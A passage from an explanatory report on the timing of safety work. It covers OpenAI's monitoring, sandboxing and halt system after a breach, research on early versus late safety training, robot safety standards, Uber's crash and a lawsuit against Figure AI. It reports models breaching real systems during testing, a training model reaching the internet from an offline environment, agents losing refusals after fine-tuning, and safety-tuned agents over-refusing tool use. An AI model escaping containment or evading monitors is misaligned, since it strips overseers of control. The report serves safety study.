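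Monitoring also had gaps. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run that used tools. A second reason to act came on 7 August, when the company told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model.

Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it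 paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

OpenAI put untrusted code in stronger sandboxes, isolated risky jobs from the internet and from other internal networks, and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tool-using tests for models above a set level of ability. Small detectors now examine every token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough systems. If these find a likely serious violation, they page staff, who are expected to pause the job unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

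Even so, on 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to be offline. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and somebody ended it by hand two and a half hours later. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, OpenAI admits that its safety argument had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

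The company then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. Since July it had cut most of the connections through which models might reach the internet, but had kept some for purposes such as logging and login checks. When its own agents attacked the remaining connections, they found weaknesses in almost every one. The company had to find every existing route to the internet, just as developers must find every route to an agent's tools when they add a checkpoint late. If OpenAI had designed the network as closed from the beginning, the network might still have had flaws, but probably fewer routes to the internet.

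During training, OpenAI's models can now practise browsing on a stored copy of web pages, which Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes as an "offline world". OpenAI has also reserved computing power for continuous attacks on its own defences.

In November OpenAI introduced a central halt system called Control Room. Each research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks that number before it produces any output. Once somebody halts the job, the model's output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every job is refused. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the model because researchers keep changing their own code, while nearly all model output passes through a few uniform routes.

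The 35 seconds and the two and a half hours measure different things. The 35 seconds begin after someone, or the monitoring system, has decided to stop the job. Making that decision seems to have taken up much of the September delay, and Control Room can't shorten that step. Diario TI points out that OpenAI has not explicitly connected the new system with the September incident.

OpenAI has not given a total cost, though in August it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches, so monitoring $1 million of activity would cost about $200,000. Starting earlier would not have avoided this running cost, but it could have avoided the job-by-job migration, which OpenAI had to do because existing experiments, possibly hundreds of them, already relied on the looser environment.

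By November 2026, OpenAI was monitoring most internal and external uses of its leading models and required a safety review before each model moved to the next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company concedes that the new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also moving safeguards earlier in development.

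Anthropic, by contrast, said in August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic too had found that its models had breached real systems during testing, so its position doesn't show that it had built its controls in time.

### Microsoft's Recall

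Microsoft's Recall regularly saves pictures of a Windows user's screen so that the user can search them later. It is not an agent, but its delay is unusually easy to date. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 and planned to release it on 18 June. Security researchers soon showed that the stored record was poorly protected, and Microsoft pulled Recall from the launch a few days beforehand. It then made the feature optional, encrypted the stored pictures, moved their processing into a protected part of the computer and required users to confirm their identity before searching. Volunteer testers received the new version in November 2024, and general release began in April 2025, ten months after the original date. Microsoft therefore added these controls after building the product but before most customers received it.

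### Which changes went deep, and which saved time

| Case | How long it took | Depth of the change | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 20 weeks to the first rules, still under revision after 20 months | Redesign of a shared standard | More integration work, but fewer login screens where a company manages access |
| Replit | Work began within two days; some older apps still need manual setup | Redesign of where data lives | An extra step when publishing |
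| Claude Code | 8 months to the sandbox, 13 to automatic checks | Mostly wrappers | 84% fewer prompts in internal use |
| OpenAI | Pauses of two weeks and 11 days; halt system about four months after the breach | Redesign of networks and sandboxes, with monitoring around them | Slower model releases |
| Recall | Ten months past the planned date | Redesign of storage and access | An identity check before use |

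The times fit the earlier point that a design is harder to change once other people have built on it. Replit owned the agent, the databases and the publishing process, so it could begin work over a weekend, but each new MCP rule depended on thousands of server owners to adopt it. OpenAI was in between because it had to move the jobs of many research teams.

Claude Code is the clearest example of a late control that made a product faster to use. It got faster because a quick guard model replaced slow approval prompts. The case shows that a team with slow approvals may do better by replacing them with a faster control than by keeping or removing them. It isn't evidence that agents are faster with controls than without them, since users who had already switched off all prompts gained no speed from the guard model and probably lost a little.

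Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a similar example in MCP, where an administrator authorizes a connection once and employees get access the first time they log in. The company still controls who can use what, and employees no longer click through a consent screen for each tool. This was possible only because the June 2025 redesign had moved logins to a separate service.

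None of the five cases gives a value for the late-cost multiple, k, because nobody built the early version for comparison. But they do show a gap in the break-even rule, which counts the cost of a delay only for the team that builds early. OpenAI and Microsoft both waited and then had to stop anyway, at a time they had not chosen. If the shop has to switch off its refund agent for two weeks while it replaces the permissions, it loses another $20,000 in savings. With an 80% chance of needing the permissions, this raises the expected cost of waiting by $16,000, from $136,000 to $152,000, and doubles the advantage of building early to $32,000. A team can avoid most of this extra cost if it can introduce the new control while the old one is still working, as Anthropic did with the sandbox.

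## Training safety into a model early or late

Researchers can compare early and late safety work directly, which the five companies' cases don't allow. They can train several copies of a language model on nearly the same text, introduce the safety material at different points, and test how each copy tends to behave. These experiments are the closest thing available to a controlled test of timing, but they cover only the model's behavior, and an agent needs other controls too.

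### The usual order

In pretraining, a model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, developers use a much smaller set of conversations and ratings to teach it to answer requests helpfully and refuse harmful ones. Some teams then fine-tune the model for agent tasks by training it further on records of completed work, such as finding and filling in a form on a website.

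Safety training usually comes after pretraining because teaching a model to refuse requests is of little use until it can follow them. Redoing safety training also takes much less computation than redoing pretraining. Each training run of a fairly small model in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, while *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) safety-trained a larger, finished model in ten minutes on eight chips. Developers' priorities are another reason for the order. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, observes that accuracy has traditionally been the main design requirement for learning algorithms, and that industry gives safety less priority because its value is hard to turn into money.

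### Safety data during pretraining

The comparison between early and late safety training goes back to Korbak, Shi and colleagues' *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They trained very small models (124 million parameters) and labelled each sentence of the training text as good or bad so that they could later ask the models for the good kind. Some models were trained with labels throughout, others with labels only in the last half or last tenth of training. In the test on avoiding personal information, the model with labels throughout produced about 1.3 pieces of it per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 for labels in the last half and 2.3 for labels in the last tenth.

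But the model that started early was also trained on far more labelled text, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. Korbak and colleagues link the benefit to the quantity of feedback.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried a more elaborate version on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the harm, turned the worst ones into refusals and moral lessons, and put warning tags in harmful text. They trained a comparison model on ordinary web text. Both models then went through the same post-training, including practice at refusing, and afterwards both complied with almost no harmful requests.

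The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned both models on harmless maths problems. The ordinary model then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the safety-pretrained one with 8.4%. The 8.4% figure is for the full method, which also steers the model's output away from anything it associates with the warning tag. The rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons brought compliance down to 20.0% without the tags. When the researchers introduced the tags only in post-training, compliance after the maths fine-tuning was about 30%, compared with about 8% when they used them in pretraining.

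This is good evidence that early safety training can survive later changes better, at least in a small model. It doesn't show that early training can replace late training, because both models had late training.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the kind of model and the safety data the same and varied when they introduced the data. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens, beginning with safe text only. They added the safety data at the very start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never.

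The best time to start depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary generation, the models that started after 20% or 60% of training were the safest before fine-tuning, and starting at about 20% kept the model safest after fine-tuning on maths. With the method that steers away from the warning tag, starting at once was best, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. Average scores on capability tests ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model that started at once scored highest.

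An earlier start still meant more safety data, so this experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity either. But the earliest start didn't always give the best results, as it should have if quantity explained everything.

Tice and colleagues found that starting fairly late could work nearly as well as starting early. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that included about 1% invented documents about AI systems behaving well. Each test question offered a choice between two actions. For example, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. Adding the documents cut the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the share was 34% without the documents and 9% with them.

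Adding the documents only in the last tenth of this training gave most of the benefit. If the computation needed is proportional to the amount of text, a developer could revise that stage in roughly 1,800 chip-hours instead of 20,000. Capability fell by at most four percentage points on average across seven benchmarks.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that gains from this late stage of pretraining were less robust under conditions it describes as likely in commercial training, and that small amounts of conflicting data afterwards could override what the model had learned. The experiments mostly used one simple setting and a single run for each condition, so the question is still open.

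### Leaving knowledge out

A developer can also keep a model from learning something by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on sensitive biology, as a stand-in for knowledge that might help somebody make a biological weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power and did not noticeably reduce performance on unrelated subjects.

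The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtering held up for 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added in post-training typically fail within a few hundred.

This seems to conflict with a result from Maini and colleagues, whose model became less safe when they only removed harmful text. Its compliance after the maths training rose from 38.8% to 43.8%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with anything. A model may need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise it. If they are right, filtering would do almost nothing for the refund shop, because an agent can send money to the wrong card without rare knowledge.

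Filtering also fails when the model is given the missing information. The filtered models could answer biology questions well if the prompt included the relevant passage, and an agent with a search tool may be able to find that passage itself. A post-training method that disrupts the model's processing of harmful topics still worked when the passage was supplied, so it complemented filtering. Even together, though, the two methods did not withstand fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

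### When agent training comes last

Teams that build agents often work in the opposite order, starting with a model that already refuses harmful requests and then training it to complete tasks. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, did this using only harmless examples. After training on web tasks, Llama-3.1-8B completed 22.4% of ordinary tasks, up from 2.4%. It also completed 39 of 63 harmful tasks, up from 15, and refused five, down from 20.

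Lost refusals probably explain only part of that increase. The model completed 24 more harmful tasks but refused only 15 fewer, so before training it had probably tried some of these tasks and failed. After training, Qwen2.5-7B completed four times as many harmful web tasks, even though it refused slightly more of them. A team that measures safety by counting completed harmful tasks could therefore judge an agent safe when it is only incompetent.

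The problem extended beyond small open models. When Hahm and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on coding tasks, its refusal rate for harmful coding tasks fell from 19.9% to 3.2%.

Adding a few words to the start of each reply restored many refusals. Llama's refusals usually began with "I can't" or "I cannot", so the researchers tried starting every reply of the trained agent with "I can't". The web agent then refused every harmful task, but it completed less than half as many harmless ones as before. The researchers then had another model suggest other openings and kept the one that best balanced refusals against useful work. With that opening, the Llama web agent refused 79.4% of harmful tasks, and performance on harmless tasks fell by an average of 1.8% across the models. The model's internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests after agent training,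 which probably explains why a few words were enough.

The repair worked less well for code. The Llama coding agent refused 35.6% of harmful tasks with the new opening and 39.1% with a guard model added.

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected to find similar erosion but mostly didn't. He used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 144 simulated tasks, most of which involved legitimate but risky requests. In one, a user with a full disk asks the agent to delete as many files as possible, and a safe agent should first work out which files matter. Plaut trained the models for safety, then for helpfulness, and found that 84% of the safety gain remained.

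Both results may be right. Hahm and colleagues trained models to imitate completed tasks and tested whether they refused harmful requests, while Plaut trained on pairs of better and worse attempts and tested for carelessness. Plaut's method also limits how much each round of training can change a model, which may have preserved what it learned earlier. The order of training evidently isn't enough to predict the outcome, which also depends on what the later training rewards.

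All 19 open models Plaut tested typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. These included the four he later trained, which had already had safety training from their developers. A shop that knows a model refuses to write malware still knows little about whether it will check an order before refunding it.

### The safety tax

Safety training can also make a model less capable, a loss that researchers call the safety tax or alignment tax. Huang and colleagues measured this loss on a 32-billion-parameter model that another team had trained to reason step by step. Huang's team trained the model on 1,000 safety examples, using either short, fixed refusals or refusals with longer reasoning.

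| Stage | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful questions that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then safety training with reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 30.9 points, more than the model had gained from learning to reason. Training on reasoned refusals lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. Ten minutes of training adds very little to the cost of building a model, but the loss of accuracy affects every task the model does afterwards.

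Huang and colleagues didn't test the opposite order on the same data, so their results don't show that adding safety late is worse than adding it early. Their table suggests that the opposite order has problems too, because reasoning training more than tripled the harmful answers from a model that had started out fairly safe. Training for both goals at once may not avoid the problem either. When Plaut tried it, the models showed the same trade-off between safety and helpfulness as the others, even though his data included attempts that scored well on both.

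Safety fine-tuning can severely reduce an agent's ability to complete tasks. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), it cut a small model's success rate on tasks with several rounds of tool calls from 64% to 17%, largely because the model learned to refuse or avoid using tools. The safety data's developers had reported almost no loss, but they had tested on easier tasks.

Researchers have since found ways to reduce the safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that existing remedies help but leave a slight loss in performance. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several remedies, including using better safety examples and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) proposes choosing examples of moderate difficulty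 and rewarding the model for results that a program can check. It defines the tax as how far the model's score falls after safety training, so the tax is zero if the score stays the same or rises.

The pretraining experiments come close to that. Maini and colleagues found no meaningful loss on standard benchmarks, and in the experiment by Sam and colleagues, the model whose safety training started earliest had the best average score. But these were small models with little capability to lose. The one with the best average solved only 7.4% of a set of school maths problems. Nobody in these studies made the same safety improvement early and late in one model's training and compared how much capability was lost.

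### The cost of changing an early decision

Of the controls covered so far, only filtering might justify the famous hundredfold figure. Filtering the text before pretraining takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, but a developer who wants the same filter afterwards has to pretrain again, which takes more than 100 times as much compute as the filtering. This comparison leaves out the staff time needed to design the filter, which could be considerable, and assumes that no cheaper method would work. In ordinary tests, O'Brien and colleagues found that post-training methods suppressed the targeted knowledge about as well as filtering. Filtering's main advantage was in resisting tampering, which matters most when a developer publishes the model for anyone to download and modify.

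A developer who filters out too much will probably find it hard to teach the model the missing material later, just as an attacker would. The simpler of O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed over 8% of the pretraining documents because it was designed to err on the side of caution, and some of the biology it removed would be useful to a hospital or a vaccine laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep the filtered model and let trusted users connect it to a database of the missing knowledge. The company could then make part of the decision after training, by choosing who gets access.

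The refund shop, like most teams, buys a finished model, so it can't choose when its supplier introduces safety data. It can decide whether to fine-tune the model and, if it does, whether to include examples of requests that the agent should refuse or question.

### Trained behaviour and fixed limits

Even good safety training only makes a harmful action less likely. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, with and without tools. On average, the share of harmful requests they failed to refuse was 5.7 percentage points higher with tools. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest failure rate without tools, 13.6%, but its rate rose to 18.1% with them.

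*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) studies simulated financial transactions and distinguishes what a model says, what violations it attempts and what takes effect. Training can influence all three. A permission limit prevents violations from taking effect without changing what the model says or attempts, so engineers who need a dependable way to stop violations tend to keep that control separate from the model.

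The results on training order are therefore weak evidence about when to build permissions or sandboxes. More training can weaken a model's refusals because it changes the parameters they depend on, but it can't add a destination field to a payment tool. Building a sandbox before the model learns to code doesn't make the sandbox stronger either. The case for building these controls early has to rest on the cost of redesign and the harm done before they are in place.

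The experiments affect how much the shop can rely on its model's good behaviour after a change. If the shop fine-tunes the agent on a year of successful refunds, it should rerun the cases the agent ought to refuse, even though every training example was harmless. The limit on the payment tool will still hold, but the agent may hit it more often.

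## How robot builders order safety work

A robot arm's main computer, like an AI agent, may plan an action that its builders want to prevent, so they add limits on the arm that apply whatever the computer plans. Machinery standards set the order of this safety work, most of which comes before the arm runs near people. But robots had worked in factories for decades before the industry wrote down that order for them, and builders of humanoid robots are now repeating some of that history.

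### One arm, step by step

Suppose a factory wants a robot arm to lift metal parts out of a press and stack them in a crate. Under ISO 12100, the international standard for assessing and reducing risk in machinery, the builder first describes the task, including how heavy the parts are, how far and how fast the arm moves, and who will come near it. The description must also cover foreseeable misuse, such as a worker reaching in for a dropped part.

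Robot builders can easily overlook someone who needs protection. *Guidelines For Robotics Safety* (1987), from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during programming, cleaning, adjustment or repair. The person who frees a jammed part has to get close to the moving arm, even though the operator who swaps full crates for empty ones may never do so.

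The builder then assesses the risk for each person, task and hazard by estimating how bad an injury could be, how often the person is exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. An arm that could crush a maintenance worker against the press is a serious hazard even if somebody enters the robot's work area only once a week.

The builder reduces the risks only after that, starting with changes to the design. A smaller arm might do the job with less force. Mechanical stops could keep it from swinging towards the aisle, and a conveyor could carry the crates out so nobody has to go in for them. Leveson also prefers eliminating a hazard to protecting people from it.

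Guards and protective stops deal with the hazards that remain. The builder puts a fence around the arm, with a gate that stops the robot when somebody opens it. According to OSHA, a worker must close the gate and then use a switch outside the fence to restart the arm. If the crates leave through a gap in the fence, the builder can put a light curtain across the gap, which stops the arm when a person breaks a beam.

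The curtain has to be far enough away for the arm to stop before the person reaches it. Safety standards commonly assume that people approach at 1.6 metres per second. If the curtain, the controller and the brakes need half a second between them, the minimum distance is:

1.6 m/s × 0.5 s = 0.8 m

The builder adds an allowance for how far a hand can get through the curtain before the curtain detects it.

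The most reliable way to get the half-second figure is to test the real arm with a real load. So even in the prescribed order, the machine runs before its safeguards are final, but with temporary protection for the people testing it. The Robotic Industries Association's *American National Standard for Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (1999) has a separate clause on interim safeguards during testing and start-up.

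Warnings and training come last. The 1999 standard requires a warning where neither design nor protection can eliminate a hazard, and OSHA doesn't accept lights and sirens as safeguards on their own. The builder then goes back to the risk assessment, because a safeguard can create a new hazard. For example, cutting all power can make the arm fall or throw the part it is holding. In one accident on OSHA's list, an operator moved a robot's arm into a position that triggered its emergency stop, which delayed the release of stored air pressure. When the robot came out of the stop, the arm jumped and jammed the operator's thumb.

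### How reliable a stop has to be

A gate switch doesn't protect anyone if it jams or its signal doesn't reach the motors. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, therefore grades each safety function from level a to level e. The risk assessment determines which level a function needs. If the arm could cause a serious injury and people are often near it but could probably get out of the way, the stop has to meet level d.

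Each level allows a range of dangerous failures per hour, which are failures that would stop the function from working when somebody needs it. The last column below applies those ranges to a fleet of 500 robots that each run 6,000 hours a year.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Expected per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30 to 300 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 9 to 30 |
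| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 3 to 9 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 0.3 to 3 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0.03 to 0.3 |

These failures can injure someone only if a person is in danger before the fault is noticed. Builders rely on analysis more than experience because operating hours accumulate too slowly to confirm such low failure rates. To be 95% confident from operation alone that a stop fails less than once in a million hours, a company would need about three million hours without a failure. Builders instead use failure data for each component, automatic self-tests and, at the higher levels, two separate channels, so that one broken wire can't keep the robot from stopping.

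A separate safety controller usually runs these functions. Its program is short and rarely changes. It might stop the arm if the gate opens, or if the arm moves faster than 250 millimetres per second while a programmer is standing beside it. This lets the main computer run complicated software or get weekly updates without anyone having to recalculate the stop's reliability.

ISO 10218, which applies these general methods to industrial robots, is still changing more than 60 years after the first industrial robot. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the 2025 edition clarified the functional safety requirements, divided robots into two classes for those requirements, and set out a test for the maximum force of a Class I robot. The 2011 edition had relied mainly on one general requirement, roughly level d with two channels, and left builders to work out more of the details. The 2025 edition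 also took in the rules for robots that share a space with people, which had been in a separate document, and added cybersecurity where it affects safety.

### Twenty-five years of robots before a standard

The American engineer George Devol filed a patent for a programmable arm in 1954, and General Motors began using one in a die-casting factory in 1961. The first recorded death came in 1979, when a robot killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) issued a safety alert in December 1984, and the first US robot safety standard followed in 1986.

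Even the count of deaths was unreliable. OSHA says the 1984 alert drew on the "first identified" robot-related death in the United States, but Williams had died five years earlier.

Robot builders had some guidance before 1986. Factories had long put guards on presses and saws, and OSHA had published a general manual on machine guarding by 1980. Builders had less guidance on problems specific to robots. A robot arm can stand still for a minute and then swing across a large space, and somebody may have to stand within its reach, with the power on, to program it.

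Some of that knowledge came from accidents. In eight of the ten that OSHA's guidelines describe, someone was removing a part, or was adjusting, programming or repairing a machine, or had just finished doing so. Other knowledge came from tests. The 1999 standard requires new robots to have a three-position switch on the pendant, the handheld control that a programmer uses inside the fence. The robot moves only while the programmer holds the switch in its middle position. Tests had shown that frightened people may either let go of an object or grip it harder, and an engineer listing hazards at a desk could easily have missed the second reaction. The robot therefore has to stop in both cases.

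Like agent developers, robot builders discovered some hazards only by running their systems, but they could have done that away from unprotected workers. The need to put a fast, heavy arm behind a fence was clear without 25 years of accident reports.

### The retrofit clause of 1999

When the US industry revised its standard in 1999, it had to decide what to do about robots already in service. The committee that approved the revision included representatives of Ford, General Motors, several robot makers, an insurer and the autoworkers' union. Clause 1.3.4 exempted an existing workcell from a retrofit if it met the standard in force when the factory installed it and also satisfied two conditions:

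- Anyone who entered the robot's restricted space would interrupt its automatic cycle.
- The emergency stop circuits fully met NFPA 79, the US electrical standard for industrial machinery, on the date of installation.

Any other workcell needed a retrofit within 24 months of the standard's approval on 21 June 1999. A 1994 workcell with an interlocked fence and proper emergency stops could stay as it was, while one with only a chain around it had until June 2001. New workcells had 36 months to comply with the full standard, a year longer than old ones that needed a retrofit.

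Even with the exemption, owners had to bring some pendants up to date, along with equipment for checking a program at full speed while a person is inside the fence. That makes sense because the fence can't protect somebody inside it.

The committee was less strict about old workcells than new ones. For the circuits in a retrofit, the Robotic Industries Association recommended at least the second-lowest of its four grades, which has a single channel. Only the highest grade guarantees that the robot will still stop after any one component fails. Perhaps the committee thought a modest improvement in every dangerous workcell was better than an excellent one that owners would put off, though the standard includes no reason for the choice or estimate of the cost of retrofits.

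The required work also involved fairly few changes to the robot itself. A factory can build a fence around an old robot and wire the gate to its stop circuit without redesigning the arm. The standard required new robots to have a safety stop circuit that a factory could connect to outside devices. Similarly, a single checkpoint in the refund agent would give the shop a place to add rules.

Compliance with the standard was voluntary, as with all American National Standards. But in 1987 OSHA had told its inspectors that they could use the 1986 edition to evaluate robot safety, so a factory that ignored the standard might still have had to defend itself to an inspector.

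### Digit's changing safety controls

Agility Robotics, a company in Oregon, makes a two-legged robot called Digit that carries loads in factories and warehouses. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, Agility began as a small academic research team. Safety was "far from a priority" then because the robots were for the team's own use and stayed away from the public. Safety became central once the company started selling them.

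By the third generation of Digit, the only functional safety feature was a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot. This was an improvement, but it introduced a hazard that, according to Agility, nobody had allowed for. If communication with the robot failed, Digit fell over. A conventional arm bolted to the floor can usually stop safely when it loses signal or power, but a robot on two legs needs power to stay upright.

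Agility Robotics next put a safety controller inside its robot Digit to step in if the main control system had a bug or made a bad decision. The company also gave customers' staff a control pendant and added a category 1 stop, which brings a machine to a controlled halt before cutting its power. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop gently without falling. Agility announced the controller and the stop in March 2025, after Digit had already worked at customers' sites.

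Even these controls couldn't guarantee the safety of people nearby, so Agility kept every Digit in the field behind physical barriers. Agility had started with weak internal controls and added better ones late, but the barriers provided much of the protection that the robot's own controls couldn't yet provide, so the company didn't have to expose its customers' workers to the robot while the company learned.

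The fence also limited what Agility could sell. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the company's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says a warehouse can't hold 150 robots if each needs plexiglass walls measuring 10 by 20. If he meant feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet. The robots also couldn't do jobs in aisles where people were working.

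On 15 September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, the fifth generation of its humanoid robot, which it designed to work near people without barriers. Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* describes sensors and AI software for detecting people, and an independent safety controller that oversees the response. Digit 5 can move away, stop or sit down, which addresses the fall hazard more directly than cutting the power would. Lights and sounds show people what it is about to do.

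In October, Agility added a safety layer from another company, FORT Robotics. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a pendant that lets a manager stop a robot immediately, and systems that give Digit information beyond what its own sensors provide. Digit again has controls outside the robot, but this time they supplement the onboard controller.

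Digit 5 is not yet in general use. In an October release, Agility Robotics said that final certification by an outside body was still to come, and that it expected early access in the first half of 2027 and wider availability over the six to nine months after that. OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus* had reported an earlier target of full commercial availability in early 2027.

Agility often mentions Digit's 65,000 hours of operation. The experience must have taught the company a lot about what customers need and how the robot breaks down, but it is weak evidence that the new controls are reliable. Even if no safety function had failed, one could conclude from the hours alone, with 95% confidence, only that such failures happen less than about once in 22,000 hours, which is good enough for level a. The hours also came from earlier Digits, which worked behind barriers at customers'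 sites and had different safety systems. An earlier Digit passed an independent evaluation against OSHA's industrial safety standards on a customer's production line, but the case for working without a fence has to rest mainly on new analysis and tests.

The detection software makes that analysis harder. Unlike a gate switch, which is either open or closed, software that recognises people can miss somebody crouching behind a pallet. If it does, even a perfectly reliable safety controller won't stop the robot. Agility accepts that it has to measure how often its AI models fail and keep checking them after deployment. Claims Journal also notes that humanoids with legs are less predictable than similar robots on wheels and pose a greater risk to people nearby.

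Agility has a great deal of money at stake in the result. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) lists $1.8 million in sales and a $140 million operating loss for 2025. One customer has ordered more than $300 million worth of Digit 5 robots over several years. Agility hopes to deploy about 800 of them in 2027, and at its rental price of $8,500 a month each, they would bring in $6.8 million a month. The company therefore has equally strong reasons to finish the safety work and to want a favorable result.

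### Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, came from the factory with automatic emergency braking, but Uber had modified it to disable that function whenever the computer, rather than a person, was driving.

Uber also prevented its own software from braking hard in an emergency, telling investigators that this reduced erratic driving. A test car that brakes for harmless objects, such as plastic bags, is unpleasant to ride in and may be hit from behind. Uber reduced these false stops by relying on the person in the driver's seat to handle emergencies.

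The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in November 2019. *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, in Bus & Motorcoach News, reports that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Smart Cities Dive reports that the system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the situation was already beyond what it was designed to handle. The operator was looking down towards her phone.

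NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* identifies the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The board also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of operators. By the logic of ISO 12100, Uber had replaced a protective device with an instruction to a person, the kind of measure the standard ranks last.

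Uber disabled Volvo's automatic braking before its own software could do the same job. There can be good reasons not to let two systems control the same brakes, but Uber could have waited to disable Volvo's until its own was ready. After the crash, Uber made extensive changes and told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, Fortune (2019) reported. Better braking software was evidently possible, although by then Uber's engineers had the advantage of knowing exactly how the crash happened.

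The stated reason for limiting the brakes on Uber's self-driving car was how the car drove. Uber was competing to develop self-driving cars, and the crash is often treated as a lesson about commercial pressure, but the findings about the brakes don't show that executives traded safety for an earlier launch.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, a California company that builds humanoid robots, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he alleges that the company rejected several of his safety concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly, and that it fired him days after he raised concerns with executives.

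According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Gruendel says he warned the chief executive that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also says he prepared a safety plan for two prospective investors, and that the company "gutted" it the same month it closed a large funding round.

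Figure AI says that Gruendel's allegations are false and that it dismissed him for poor performance. No ruling on the claims appears to be public, and it is unclear whether the case is still active.

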